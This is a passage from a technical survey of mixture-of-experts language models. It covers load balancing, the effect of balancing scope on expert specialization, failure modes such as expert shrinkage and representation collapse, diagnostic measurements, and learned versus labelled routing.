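One way to balance the load is to put busy experts on the same processors as idle ones, but this fails when a few experts receive most of the tokens (*CRAFT*, 2026). In the four-expert example, no arrangement on two processors brings the busier processor's load below 0.7, because expert 1 alone has that much. Replication solves this by copying the busy expert. If both processors hold expert 1, the system can split its tokens so that each processor gets half the total work.

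DeepSeek-V3 used both in deployment. To process users' prompts, 32 processors each held eight experts plus one copy of a busy expert, and the system recalculated which experts to copy about every ten minutes. Such plans rely on recent loads, and later studies disagree about how well they work. *ISER-MoE* reports that, for a fixed mix of requests, most of the imbalance is stable and a plan based on past loads removes most of it. But *EasyBalance* (2026) reports only marginal gains from adding eight copies to the 128 experts of Qwen3-30B, and *UltraEP* (2026) found that outdated plans can make the imbalance worse. The loads depend heavily on the task, so a plan suited to one mix of requests can fail on the next.

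Newer systems therefore adjust much more often. *A Per-Step Load-Balancing Engine for Expert-Parallel MoE Serving* (2026) still updates its plan for which experts to copy infrequently, but recalculates at every step how to divide tokens between the copies. With 64 processors, dividing tokens in fixed proportions was worse than not balancing at all. UltraEP does its planning on the processors for every layer and small batch. *TopoEP* (2026) also accounts for the slower connections between groups of processors, where moving a token can take more time than it saves.

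Nguyen and colleagues' method moves experts only when needed. It first caps each processor's work, by default at the average. It then goes through the experts from busiest to least busy and gives each expert's own processor as many of that expert's tokens as fit under the cap. It sends any remaining tokens, with a copy of the expert's weights, to the processor with the least work.

In the example, with one expert per processor and 100,000 tokens, each processor is capped at 25,000. Expert 1 has 70,000 tokens, and its own processor keeps 25,000 of them. Processor 4 is idle and takes 25,000, processor 3 takes 15,000 and processor 2 takes 5,000. All four then have 25,000 tokens, but expert 1's weights have to be sent to three other processors. The model's output doesn't change, since every token still goes through the expert the router chose.

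On real mathematical text, the method made gpt-oss-20b up to 2.2 times as fast as standard expert parallelism and gpt-oss-120b up to 1.9 times as fast. In fine-tuning, gpt-oss-20b reached comparable accuracy 1.25 times as fast. The gain was smaller because saving the model and updating its weights took much of the time. When loads are nearly even, the planning slightly slows the model down, so the method ran only when the busiest expert had at least 1.3 times the average load.

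## How balancing changes what experts specialize in

Whether experts can specialize under balancing depends on the balancing scope, the set of tokens over which loads must be even. If the scope is a large batch of mixed text, some experts can specialize in code and others in mathematics while every load stays even. If the scope is a single document that contains only code, the mathematics experts must process some of that code to keep the loads even.

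### Even loads within one document

Small scopes are common because of how training software divides the work. Large models train on many processors at once, each handling a micro-batch of a few sequences, sometimes only one. Qiu, Huang and colleagues found in *Demons in the Detail* (2025) that most open-source training frameworks compute the load-balancing loss within each micro-batch and then average the results. Training teams also tend to fill a micro-batch with one kind of text, which makes the data mix easier to control. The usual setup therefore comes close to balancing each document separately. Mixing sources within a sequence would help only a little, since a sequence of 8,192 tokens holds about five documents of average length by Falke and colleagues' count.

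Suppose a model has four experts and top-2 routing, and its input is two equally long documents, one of code and one of mathematics. The router sends every code token to experts 1 and 2, with softmax values of 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05 for the four experts. It sends every mathematics token to experts 3 and 4, with the values reversed. Over both documents, each expert gets a quarter of the assignments. The table applies the load-balancing loss from the previous section to this example. It gives the gradients for a code token's scores, without the factor N/T.

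| Balancing scope | Shares of assignments (experts 1 to 4) | Loss | Gradient, expert 1 | Gradient, expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The code document alone | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1.8 | 0.0225 | −0.0225 |
| Both documents | 0.25 each | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |

If the balancing loss is computed over the code document alone, training lowers the token's scores for the code experts and raises them for the mathematics experts, even though the experts' loads are already even over the two documents combined. If the loss is computed over both documents, it has no effect on the token.

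### A test with a known answer

Falke and colleagues built the MoE Routing Testbed, the source of the eight-language results in earlier sections, to measure this conflict. The data are equal amounts of Wikipedia text in German, Korean, Japanese, Chinese, Hebrew, Thai, Hindi and Arabic. The model has a single transformer layer with 32 experts and top-4 routing, so each language could have four experts of its own. It has 270 million parameters, 50 million of them active for each token, and was trained on about 10.5 billion tokens.

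A reference router, built from the language labels, stands in for the ideal division of labor. To find out which tokens belong clearly to one language, the researchers used their single-token classifier. It has no attention, because a version that could see the neighboring words labelled even digits and punctuation almost perfectly, which made it useless for finding the tokens that all languages share. Tokens that the classifier identified correctly and with high confidence counted as language-specific. With experts numbered from 0 to 31 and languages d from 0 to 7, the reference router changes each token's scores as follows:

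$$s_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} s_i & \text{if the token is generic or } \lfloor i/4 \rfloor = d, \\ -\infty & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A language-specific token therefore always goes to its language's four experts, and the router learns only how to weight them. Generic tokens can go to any of the 32. The researchers varied the confidence threshold, which changed the share of tokens that had to follow the labels. The version that applied the labels to about half the tokens beat every learned router in the study and became the reference. It is an upper bound only for the routers tested, since an untested one might do better.

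Two measures compare a learned router with this reference. Write f_i for expert i's share of all assignments and f_i^d for the part of that share that comes from language d. Then, for N experts,

$$\text{routing purity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\max_d f_i^d}{f_i}, \qquad \text{expert utilization} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min\!\left(f_i, \frac{1}{N}\right).$$

An expert whose tokens are 60% Thai contributes 0.6 to the purity average, and one that receives all eight languages equally contributes 0.125. Utilization is 1 when loads are even. The loads of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the previous section's example give a utilization of 0.25 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.55.

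Falke and colleagues compute purity only over the language-specific tokens. The measure weights every expert equally, so an almost idle expert that receives only a few Thai tokens scores the maximum of 1. High purity therefore means little unless utilization is also high. Purity also misses other kinds of specialization, such as an expert that handles dates in every language.

### Scope matters more than method

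The researchers tested their four balancing methods in 98 configurations. They used scopes of 1, 2, 8, 16 and 64 sequences, where 64 was the whole batch, but ran expert bias only at the full scope. They also varied the strength of the loss and the bias from 2⁻¹⁵ to 1. Balanced assignment and Sinkhorn routing have no strength setting.

When the scope was a single sequence, weakening the balancing loss raised purity but lowered utilization, in an almost linear tradeoff. With larger scopes, the models achieved more of both, and at a large enough scope all four methods did well. Models with a better combined score on the two measures also tended to have a lower validation loss (rank correlation −0.80).

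The pattern held with seven languages instead of eight, and with 40 experts instead of 32. When the researchers split the experts into more and smaller ones, the models that predicted best had somewhat lower utilization, so balanced loads seemed to matter less. In an eight-layer model with experts in every other layer, the first expert layer hardly separated the languages, while the last separated them better than any of the one-layer models. Falke and colleagues suggest that different layers may need different balancing strengths or scopes.

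As the previous section described, these gains disappear when a strict cap on tokens per expert causes heavy dropping. The highest purity that any configuration reached also fell as the cap tightened. Falke and colleagues add that balancing to keep every expert trained only requires each one to get enough tokens over the course of training, while balancing to keep all processors equally busy requires nearly even loads in every micro-batch. The second requirement is the one that conflicts with specialization.

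Eight languages in different scripts are much easier to separate than ordinary training data. The researchers also trained the 98 small models on Dolma3, a public mix of web text and other sources, and the correlation between each configuration's loss there and its score on the eight languages fell to −0.28. They conclude that the usual validation loss is too noisy at this size to reveal good routing. The correlation could also be weak because the best settings for cleanly separated languages are not the best for mixed web text, and the small-model results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

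Falke and colleagues provide better evidence on the effect of balancing scope from a larger experiment. They trained models with 9.6 billion parameters, 0.8 billion of them active, on 2 trillion tokens of Dolma3. Each model picked 4 of 128 experts in every other layer and balanced over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. Utilization was about 0.96 in every model, but a larger scope gave lower loss on every kind of text. The gains were largest on specialized text, such as scientific papers and mathematics, and smaller on general web pages. Dolma3 has no labels that define an ideal router, so the experiment could not measure purity, and better specialization can only be inferred from which texts improved most.

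### Balancing over the whole batch

Qiu and colleagues had already found that scope mattered in language models of up to 43 billion parameters. In their method, each processor counts its own expert choices, and the processors combine their counts into the loads f_i used in the loss. The softmax averages P_i stay local, because averaging the resulting losses gives the same total as computing the loss on the whole batch. Each processor shares only one number per expert, which adds less than 3% to training time under suitable settings. When the processors together can't hold the whole batch, a buffer adds up the counts over several rounds before each weight update.

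The table gives perplexity, averaged over held-out texts from several domains. Scopes are in sequences of 4,096 tokens.

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Small scope | Perplexity | Large scope | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 | 8.167 | 512 | 8.038 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 | 7.347 | 512 | 7.198 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 | 5.778 | 512 | 5.603 |
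| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 | 5.862 | 128 | 5.779 |

Perplexity fell by 1.4% to 3%. In the smallest model, a scope of 128 sequences gave most of the gain. Widening the scope from 2 to 8 sequences helped more than running six experts per token instead of four, which takes 50% more computation in the experts. Expert bias also improved at the larger scope, from 8.521 to 8.080. Most benchmark scores rose too, though some were noisy. For example, one model scored 21.3 on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K at a scope of 4, 28.8 at 128 and 25.4 at 512.

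Nearly all the benefit of the larger scope came from the variety of its tokens, rather than from the less noisy load estimate that more tokens give. Qiu and colleagues tested this by computing the loads from a random sample of the whole batch, which was the same size as a micro-batch but as varied as the full batch. This sample achieved 98% of the perplexity gain in one setting and 91% in another.

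They also counted how often the tokens of each domain chose each expert. With micro-batch balancing, the frequencies for code, mathematics and English literature were nearly the same across experts, and none exceeded 0.15. With balancing over the whole batch, many experts had frequencies above 0.2 on mathematics. They think this partly explains why earlier studies found experts that specialize in particular words but few that specialize in whole domains.

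### What the loss does to the router

Wang and colleagues, who derived the bound on router scores in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, explain the effect through the directions that hidden states share. They write each hidden state in the scope as h_t = μ + ξ_t, where μ is common to all the tokens and the ξ_t vary at random around zero. They also simplify the balancing loss to the squared distance between the average softmax values P_i and an even 1/N. When the router scores are small, the softmax is nearly linear, and averaging over tokens removes the ξ_t:

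$$P_i \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N}\Bigl(w_i\cdot\mu - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j\cdot\mu\Bigr).$$

The loss is therefore close to its minimum only if w_i·μ is about the same for every expert. The shared direction then adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't affect routing.

Over a large mixed batch, μ reflects what all text has in common, and the router can ignore it with little harm. If the scope is one document, μ also includes the features that distinguish code from mathematics. Suppose the balancing loss makes w_i·μ_code the same for every expert, and likewise w_i·μ_math. Then w_i·(μ_code − μ_math) is also the same for every expert, so the average difference between code and mathematics no longer affects which expert the router picks. Wang and colleagues expect only part of this effect in practice because the prediction loss works against it. They offer the result as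 a possible explanation for Qiu and colleagues' findings and did not train models to test it.

Their evidence comes from finished models. In gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with the load-balancing loss, the hidden states of different tokens become more alike with depth. After layer 11, however, the router scores do not become more alike to match, and the router's rows line up less with the direction the hidden states share than with the next most important directions. Two models trained without the loss, Moonlight 16B and Trinity-Mini-Base, show no such pattern. The comparison is not clean, because Trinity-Mini-Base was trained with a different optimizer and its hidden states did not become more alike with depth, so its router had less of a shared direction to filter out.

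The load-balancing loss can make the router's rows more alike. Hidden states do not average to zero, so the gradients that the loss sends to every row can give all the rows a common component. To test this, Ahrac and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters from the same starting weights on about 50 billion tokens, one with the load-balancing loss and the other with expert bias, which sends no gradients to the router. They then measured the cosine similarity between pairs of rows, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

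| Layer | Mean cosine, load-balancing loss | Mean cosine, expert bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 0.57 | 0.13 |

On average, the rows were nearly three times as similar under the loss. Ahrac and colleagues argue that this leaves the softmax with less information for telling experts apart, but a component that all the rows share has no effect on routing. Suppose each row is the sum of a common vector of length 1.3 and an individual vector of length 1, with all of these vectors perpendicular to one another. The cosine between any two rows is then 1.69/2.69, or 0.63, as in the table. Removing the common vector would bring the cosine down to 0 without changing any routing decisions. The higher similarity therefore shows that the loss changes the router, but it doesn't by itself show that the router separates tokens less well.

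Training perplexity differed by only about 0.5%, at 15.09 with the loss and 15.01 with expert bias. The model with the loss also had a penalty on large router scores, so balancing was not quite the only difference between the two.

### Proposed repairs

Widening the scope removes much of the conflict, but researchers have also tried to encourage specialization directly. In *Advancing Expert Specialization for Better MoE*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2025) keep the load-balancing loss and add two more. An orthogonality loss penalizes overlap between the outputs of the experts that process the same token. A variance loss rewards routing weights that differ from token to token:

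$$L_v = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(g_{t,i} - \bar g_i\right)^2,$$

where g_{t,i} is expert i's routing weight for token t and ḡ_i is its average over all tokens.

They fine-tuned three existing models, each with about 16 billion parameters, and tested them on 11 benchmarks. Their method scored higher than four other balancing methods in 29 of the 33 model-benchmark pairs. On GSM8K, the weakest model scored 35.0 with their method and 15.7 with the load-balancing loss alone, while the strongest scored 87.6 and 82.3. Load imbalance hardly changed. The baselines varied a lot, and the weakest model scored 27.1 with the balancing loss from *GShard*, so the 19-point gain over the plain loss probably overstates what the new terms add.

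Fine-tuning with no balancing also beat fine-tuning with only the load-balancing loss, which suggests that the loss itself caused some of the harm. These results don't show whether the additions would help from the start of training, because the models had already learned their routing. The orthogonality loss also compares only the experts chosen for one token, so it can make those experts different without sending similar tokens to the same experts. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) adds a loss that links the expert choices of neighboring layers, and reports gains in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

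In *From Pseudo-Balancing to True Specialization*, Hou, Hou and colleagues (2026) target a different problem they call pseudo-balance, in which loads are even but the same input goes to different experts at different points in training. In a three-layer model with eight experts, the load-balancing loss reduced the consistency of assignments between passes over the data by 68%. This seems to conflict with the evidence that routes in much larger models settle early, even with balancing. But the small model's balancing was unusually strong. After adjusting for a difference in the formulas, it was at least five times the setting that Fedus and colleagues chose, and inputs switched experts more often as the strength increased.

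Their remedy, memory-aware routing, stores the last 128 hidden states that each expert received. The average of these, m_i, serves as a record of the expert's preferences, and during training the router adds half the cosine similarity between the token and this record to the expert's score:

$$s_i \leftarrow s_i + 0.5\,\cos(h, m_i).$$

After training, the router works without the memory. Hou and colleagues tested it on top of several balancing methods in small models trained on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia text.

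| Balancing method | Mixtral-style model | With memory | Llama-style model | With memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss within the micro-batch | 78.25 | 72.18 | 67.38 | 50.97 |
| Loss over the whole batch | 73.34 | 70.44 | 55.03 | 49.66 |
| Guo and colleagues' losses | 76.12 | 71.97 | 54.44 | 50.07 |

The numbers are perplexities. Balancing over the whole batch gave well over half of the combined improvement without any memory, and the memory then added 4% to 10%. Perplexities this high come from very small models. The largest test used OLMoE, which Hou and colleagues only fine-tuned. In that test, the memory raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 43.1 to 44.1. The largest relative gain, 25%, was on a set of arithmetic word problems, where the score rose from 10.6 to 13.3.

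Ahrac and colleagues used a similar record as the entire router. It chose experts by the cosine between a token and the running average of each expert's past tokens, plus an expert bias. Compared with a learned router that also used expert bias, this router cut the maximum violation from 0.084 to 0.037 but raised perplexity by 2.6%. The extra loss was largest on rare tokens and disappeared on the most common ones, since an average describes typical tokens best. They present the router as a test of their theory rather than a practical design.

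The most direct fix is to make the tokens in each document share experts. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) average the softmax values over a document, keep the d experts with the highest averages, and let the document's tokens choose only among those. They choose d at random for each document, from 8 to nearly all 128 experts, because models trained with a fixed d did badly with any other number of experts. The method needs document boundaries but no topic labels.

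This rule is the opposite of balancing within a document, and combining the two by computing the load-balancing loss in each micro-batch made the gradients spike repeatedly. Training was steady when loads were counted across all processors, because different documents could then use different experts.

The finished EMO model had 14 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active, and was trained on 1 trillion tokens. It scored 42.8 on MMLU and 12.0 on GSM8K, while an ordinary mixture scored 42.4 and 13.9. The difference was much larger when the researchers kept only the experts most relevant to each subject. EMO's MMLU score fell to 41.4 with 32 of the 128 experts and to 39.9 with 16, while the ordinary mixture lost about 10 and 15 points, respectively.

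An ordinary mixture-of-experts model could still learn much of this late in training. The researchers trained one normally for 1 trillion tokens, then applied the shared-expert rule for a final 50 billion. It scored 42.3 on MMLU with all its experts and 38.8 with 32 of them.

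## Failures that load counts do not show

Even when designers balance the load over varied tokens, the experts may not specialize. In this failure, called under-specialization, every expert gets its share of the tokens, so the usual measures of load look normal, but the experts do interchangeable or negligible work. The layer wastes most of its parameters, because hundreds of experts that do the same work add little more than a few would.

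### Opposite problems in early and late layers

In a 2026 post, Li, Jin and colleagues (not the group that wrote *Slicing and Dicing*) studied models with about 50 billion parameters, 1 billion of them active. Each layer picked 8 of 512 experts per token. In late layers, a minority of experts tended to dominate the output, which the researchers call over-specialization. In early layers, many experts responded to similar tokens and produced weak outputs. These layers' results often came mainly from the incoming hidden state or from a shared expert, an extra expert that processes every token.

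Early routers may be weak because the hidden states do not yet vary enough to guide routing well. Comparing the experts' parameters would not reveal the problem, because random starting weights and noisy early updates make the parameters differ even when the experts do the same work.

Li and colleagues measured the top-k margin, which is the highest router score for a token minus the lowest score among its chosen experts. With softmax weights, a margin of 0.1 gives the first expert only 1.1 times the weight of the eighth, the last one chosen, while a margin of 3 gives it 20 times the weight. They read a small margin as a sign that the router has no real preference and that similar experts could replace the chosen ones. This goes slightly too far, because the margin ignores the ninth expert, and experts with equal weights can still do different work.

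Other evidence points to weak early layers. In the models that *EAT* (2026) tested, the first 24 layers needed only 1.3 to 1.5 active experts per token, while the last seven needed all or nearly all of their chosen experts. Falke and colleagues' eight-layer model had the same weakness in its first expert layer.

### Counting tokens or adding up weights

The maximum violation normally uses token counts. Li and colleagues apply the same formula to each expert's total routing weight:

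$$\text{MaxVio}_{\text{mass}} = \frac{\max_i M_i - \text{mean}(M)}{\text{mean}(M)}, \qquad M_i = \sum_t g_{t,i}.$$

The two versions can disagree. In this example, four tokens each use two of four experts.

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on token A | 0.9 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Weight on token B | 0.9 | – | 0.1 | – |
| Weight on token C | – | 0.5 | – | 0.5 |
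| Weight on token D | – | – | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tokens received | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total weight | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

The maximum violation is 0 by count but 0.8 by weight. Expert 1 receives only a quarter of the assignments but supplies almost half of the layer's blended output.

In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues tracked both the number of tokens sent to each expert and the total gate weight each expert received, but many later training runs monitor only the token count. Measuring imbalance by weight reveals dominant experts that the count misses. It doesn't reveal interchangeable experts, because when all chosen experts have similar weights, both measures of imbalance are low and nearly equal.

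### The router z-loss

The router z-loss is a penalty on large router scores. *ST-MoE* introduced it as

$$L_z = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(\log \sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{t,j}}\Bigr)^2.$$

It was meant to limit numerical errors. Training software stores many numbers in a 16-bit format whose rounding errors grow with the size of the number, and the softmax magnifies those errors. For example, if ten experts have a score of 128 and one has 128.5, that last expert's softmax value should be 0.142. But the format rounds 128.5 to 128, which lowers the value to 0.091.

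In *ST-MoE*'s tests, four of six runs without the z-loss were stable, as were all three runs with it. This is weak evidence that the z-loss helps, because three stable runs in a row would happen about 30% of the time even if it had no effect. Quality was no worse with the z-loss, at −1.741 against −1.755 without it (higher is better). *ST-MoE* chose a z-loss coefficient of 0.001 because it gave the best quality.

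Some later papers treat the z-loss penalty as a guard against collapse. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) lists it alongside the load-balancing loss for this purpose, with a coefficient of 0.001, and *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) uses 0.01. Li and colleagues consider it a misreading to treat the z-loss as a balancing tool. They found that a large coefficient made the experts in the last layer collapse, though the same penalty happened to help the early layers.

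The formula shows why the z-loss can't be relied on for balance. The scores in the earlier example were 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. Their exponentials add up to 12.124, which has a logarithm of 2.495, so the z-loss is 6.23. Subtracting 2.495 from every score brings the z-loss to zero without changing the routing. The z-loss is also essentially zero under total collapse if, for every token, expert 1 scores 0 and all the others score −100.

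Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, analyzes the gradient. For a single token, before the coefficient, it is

$$\frac{\partial L_z}{\partial s_i} = 2\,p_i \log \sum_j e^{s_j}.$$

In the example, the gradients are 3.04, 1.12, 0.68 and 0.15, so the leading expert's score falls fastest and the gaps narrow. If the scores drop so low that the logarithm becomes negative, the signs flip, so the leading score rises fastest and the gaps widen. A large coefficient could increase concentration this way, although the formula doesn't explain why the last layer in particular collapsed.

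Kim also points out that the same coefficient can be stronger in one program than in another, because programs average the penalty over routing decisions differently. A coefficient that is safe in one program may therefore be too large in another.

### Experts that shrink to almost nothing

In a follow-up study, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 60 billion and 180 billion parameters with 768 experts per layer, top-8 routing, one shared expert and expert bias. The 60-billion-parameter model had 32 layers and only about 1 billion active parameters. They made it sparser, narrower and deeper than mainstream models so that failures would be easier to see.

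The weights of the experts in the lower layers grew at first and then shrank. In one long run, they fell to less than a tenth of their starting size. The first mixture-of-experts layer was the worst affected, while the shared expert's weights stayed a normal size. Training and validation losses kept falling as usual, and the load measures showed no distinctive sign of the problem.

The researchers then removed all the routed experts from an affected layer, and the model's quality hardly changed. The layer had in effect become a dense layer consisting of the shared expert. When an expert shrinks, its output shrinks more than its weights do. If all three of its matrices shrink to a tenth of their size, the output shrinks to roughly a thousandth.

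The team also examined published models and found collapsed layers in MiMo-v2.5-pro, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max, which suggests that the problem is not confined to unusual designs. In some layers of Kimi K3, the expert bias overrode the router's first choice for more than 70% of tokens and occasionally selected experts the router had ranked below 400th. Balanced loads in such a layer are therefore weak evidence of how the router itself ranks experts.

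### How the optimizer lets experts shrink

Jin and colleagues traced the shrinkage to a detail of AdamW, the optimizer they used. For each weight θ, AdamW keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and takes the step

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v} + \varepsilon} + \lambda\theta\right),$$

where η is the learning rate and λθ is the weight decay. The small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸, is there to prevent division by zero. Dividing by √v normally makes the step about the same size whether gradients are large or tiny, but this stops working when √v is much smaller than ε.

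This table shows the size of the first term in the brackets for a weight whose gradient stays constant.

| Gradient | ε = 10⁻⁸ | ε = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 0.001 | 0.909 |

For a weight of 0.02 and a decay rate λ of 0.1, the decay term is 0.002. In the last row with the usual ε, decay is twice as strong as learning, so the weight shrinks even if every gradient pushes it to grow. The shrinking is slow, since at a learning rate of 0.0003, decay alone would take about 77,000 steps to reduce a weight to a tenth of its size.

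Lowering ε to 10⁻¹² kept the experts from shrinking, and so did switching to Muon, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. Muon's own ε is usually 10⁻⁷, but it applies to the size of an entire matrix. Jin and colleagues estimate that for their experts this acts like an AdamW ε of about 10⁻¹¹, which helps explain why the two fixes had similar effects.

However, benchmark results didn't improve to match. The experts had normal-sized weights but apparently contributed little more than before. Jin and colleagues concluded that what happens to the lower layers is determined within the first few thousand steps. If the later layers learn to work without a layer's experts, those experts get almost no gradient, and by then a better optimizer setting can't make them useful.

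Their third fix briefly requires the model, early in training, to also predict the next token directly from the first mixture-of-experts layer's output, and adds the error to the training loss. The later layers can't reduce this error, so the early experts have to become useful. In the 180-billion-parameter model, the extra loss applied for only the first 4,000 of 135,000 steps. It prevented the collapse, improved validation loss and load balance, and raised scores by 2.8 points on MMLU and 4.8 points on the harder MMLU-Pro.

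The gain persisted after the extra loss ended, which supports the idea of a critical early period. But the extra loss also trains that layer's attention and shared expert, so some of the gain may not come from the routed experts.

### Hidden states that crowd together

Representation collapse affects the hidden states rather than the experts. *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts* (Chi, Dong and colleagues, 2022) describes how the router's gradient moves each hidden state toward the router row of a helpful expert. This pulls tokens that share an expert in the same direction, so their hidden states become more alike.

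They also argued that the hidden states could lose most of their dimensions. Their model had 32 experts and hidden states of 768 numbers, so the router's rows, one per expert, span at most 32 dimensions. This argument is weaker than the first, because the hidden states also receive gradients that don't pass through the router, and those can point in any direction.

To measure the effect, Chi and colleagues grouped tokens by expert and computed

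$$RC = \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\right),$$

where Σ_W describes the spread of hidden states within groups, Σ_B the spread between groups, and † a form of matrix inverse. Lower values mean tighter groups. RC fell steadily during pretraining in the ordinary model. In their alternative, it rose. The alternative first projects the hidden state down to 16 numbers and then scores experts by the cosine between this vector and each expert's router row, so the lengths of the vectors don't matter.

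The alternative lowered perplexity from 19.02 to 18.72 and raised the average score on seven multilingual benchmarks from 63.8 to 65.3, compared with 61.4 for a dense model. On a multilingual inference test, the full method scored 72.2, and removing the projection, the cosine or both lowered the score to between 71.4 and 71.6. However, RC alone can't show that an ordinary router does harm, because useful specialization would also produce tight groups.

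Hidden states can also affect the loads. In *Depth scaling and Muon enable balanced expert usage in MoE training*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick studied routers at random initialization. They found that even a random router spreads tokens across experts when the tokens' hidden states differ, but that routing collapses when the hidden states collapse. They recommend a depth-based scaling rule together with Muon.

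### Whether forced specialization lasts

Designers could try to avoid these failures by assigning each expert a job at the start. Ticinovic and Han (2026), in *Expert Collapse and Compositional Failure in Simple Multimodal MoE*, tested whether such a division survives further training. They trained two experts on single-modality data to force one to specialize in images and the other in text, then fine-tuned the model on images and text together.

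The first phase worked, although the experts specialized only in whole objects, such as cars, and not in attributes such as color. Fine-tuning then overwrote this structure. The model's representations grouped by modality instead of by concept, which the researchers traced to expert collapse in individual layers. The experiment used two experts, far fewer than a language model has, so it shows only that ordinary training can undo an imposed division. The effect of Jin and colleagues' extra loss did last, perhaps because the later layers had come to depend on the early experts by the time that loss ended.

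Making a router use more experts doesn't necessarily improve its predictions. *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that a seven-expert model for recognizing emotions used the equivalent of only 1.88 experts. When the modalities could inform one another before routing, the entropy of the router's choices, a measure of how evenly they are spread, more than doubled, but accuracy didn't improve. The training set had fewer than 4,000 utterances, so there may have been little for the extra experts to learn.

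### Which measurement detects which failure

The load-balancing loss can fall as the loads become less balanced. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two experts and six tokens. Expert 1 receives two tokens, each with a softmax value of 1.0. Expert 2 receives the other four, each with a value of 0.6, which leaves 0.4 for expert 1. The loads are one-third and two-thirds, but the average softmax values are 0.6 and 0.4, so the expert with the smaller load has the higher average. The loss is 2 × (1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.4) ≈ 0.93, which is lower than the value of 1 for perfect balance.

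This has been called "token gerrymandering" because expert 2 gets many tokens by small margins. With 64 experts, the loss could in principle fall to about 0.08 while 48 experts receive no tokens.

They also saw signs of it in training. They continued training a model with 64 experts per layer from step 17,000, using two settings of the balancing coefficient. With 0.05, the loss fell while the imbalance grew, whereas the imbalance did not rise with 0.005. This is a single pair of runs, but the comparison is fairly clean because both started from the same saved model.

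Overall loads can also look balanced when the router fails on one kind of token. *Multimodal Contrastive Learning with LIMoE* (2022) describes a model with far more image tokens than text tokens. Its router could spread the image tokens evenly but send all the text tokens to one expert that had no room for them, so the model dropped every text token. The balancing loss could still be within 0.5% of its minimum.

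| Measurement | What it reveals | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum violation by count | An expert that receives too many tokens | Interchangeable or shrunken experts |
| Maximum violation by weight | Experts that dominate the output despite even counts | Interchangeable experts with similar weights |
| Value of the load-balancing loss | Nothing reliably | Even severe imbalance |
| Top-k margin | A router with weak preferences | Whether experts with similar scores do different work |
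| Size of expert weights | Shrunken experts | Normal-sized experts that add little |
| Spread of hidden states within and between experts (RC) | Hidden states that crowd together | Whether the crowding does harm |
| Loads and dropped tokens for each kind of data | A neglected language or modality | Redundant experts |

None of these measurements directly tests whether the experts do useful and different work, but two interventions come closer. Removing all the routed experts from a layer, as Jin and colleagues did, shows whether they contribute anything. Replacing each token's experts with ones the router rejected shows whether the choice of experts matters. If removal hurts the model's performance but replacement doesn't, the experts are useful but interchangeable.

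Teng and colleagues ran a version of the replacement test by sending tokens to experts in the middle of the router's ranking, and the model's loss more than doubled. The experts in that model were therefore not interchangeable overall, but ruling out redundancy in the early layers would require repeating the test one layer at a time. *Coupling Experts and Routers in Mixture-of-Experts via an Auxiliary Loss* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that needs less compute and works during training. It feeds slightly altered copies of the router rows through the experts in place of real tokens, and adds a loss that ties each row to its own expert. This added loss also measures how specialized the experts have become.

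## Learned routing compared with labelled, fixed and random routing

To test whether a router needs to learn its choices, researchers train the same model several times and change only the routing rule. One copy learns its routes from prediction errors, and the others follow labels, a fixed table or a random matrix. Swapping the experts in a finished model can't answer this question, because it only tests whether that model depends on its router's choices.

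### Labels in translation

Translation suits this test because the language labels need no extra annotation. In 2021 Kudugunta and colleagues trained models to translate 15 languages to and from English, 30 language pairs in all. Their mixture-of-experts models had 32 experts and 533 million parameters, and used top-2 routing. A translation model has an encoder, which reads the source sentence, and a decoder, which writes the translation, and the two can route differently. The scores are average BLEU.

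| Encoder routing | Decoder routing | All pairs | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense model) | None | 20.0 | 23.7 | 17.5 |
| Fixed assignment by task | Fixed assignment by task | 17.6 | 25.0 | 10.2 |
| By sentence | By sentence | 19.9 | 24.1 | 16.8 |
| By token | By token | 22.6 | 24.9 | 20.4 |
| Label: language pair | Label: language pair | 21.4 | 25.2 | 16.9 |
| Label: target language | Label: target language | 22.9 | 25.6 | 20.2 |
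| By token | Label: target language | 23.6 | 26.0 | 21.1 |

The best model gave its router the target language in the decoder only, and beat token routing by one point. The researchers wrote that every form of routing with labels beat token routing, but their results contradict this. Giving the router the language pair in both the encoder and the decoder scored 21.4, and using labels in the encoder alone scored 22.3 or 22.4. They tried six variants with labels, so the best one's lead is probably slightly overstated.

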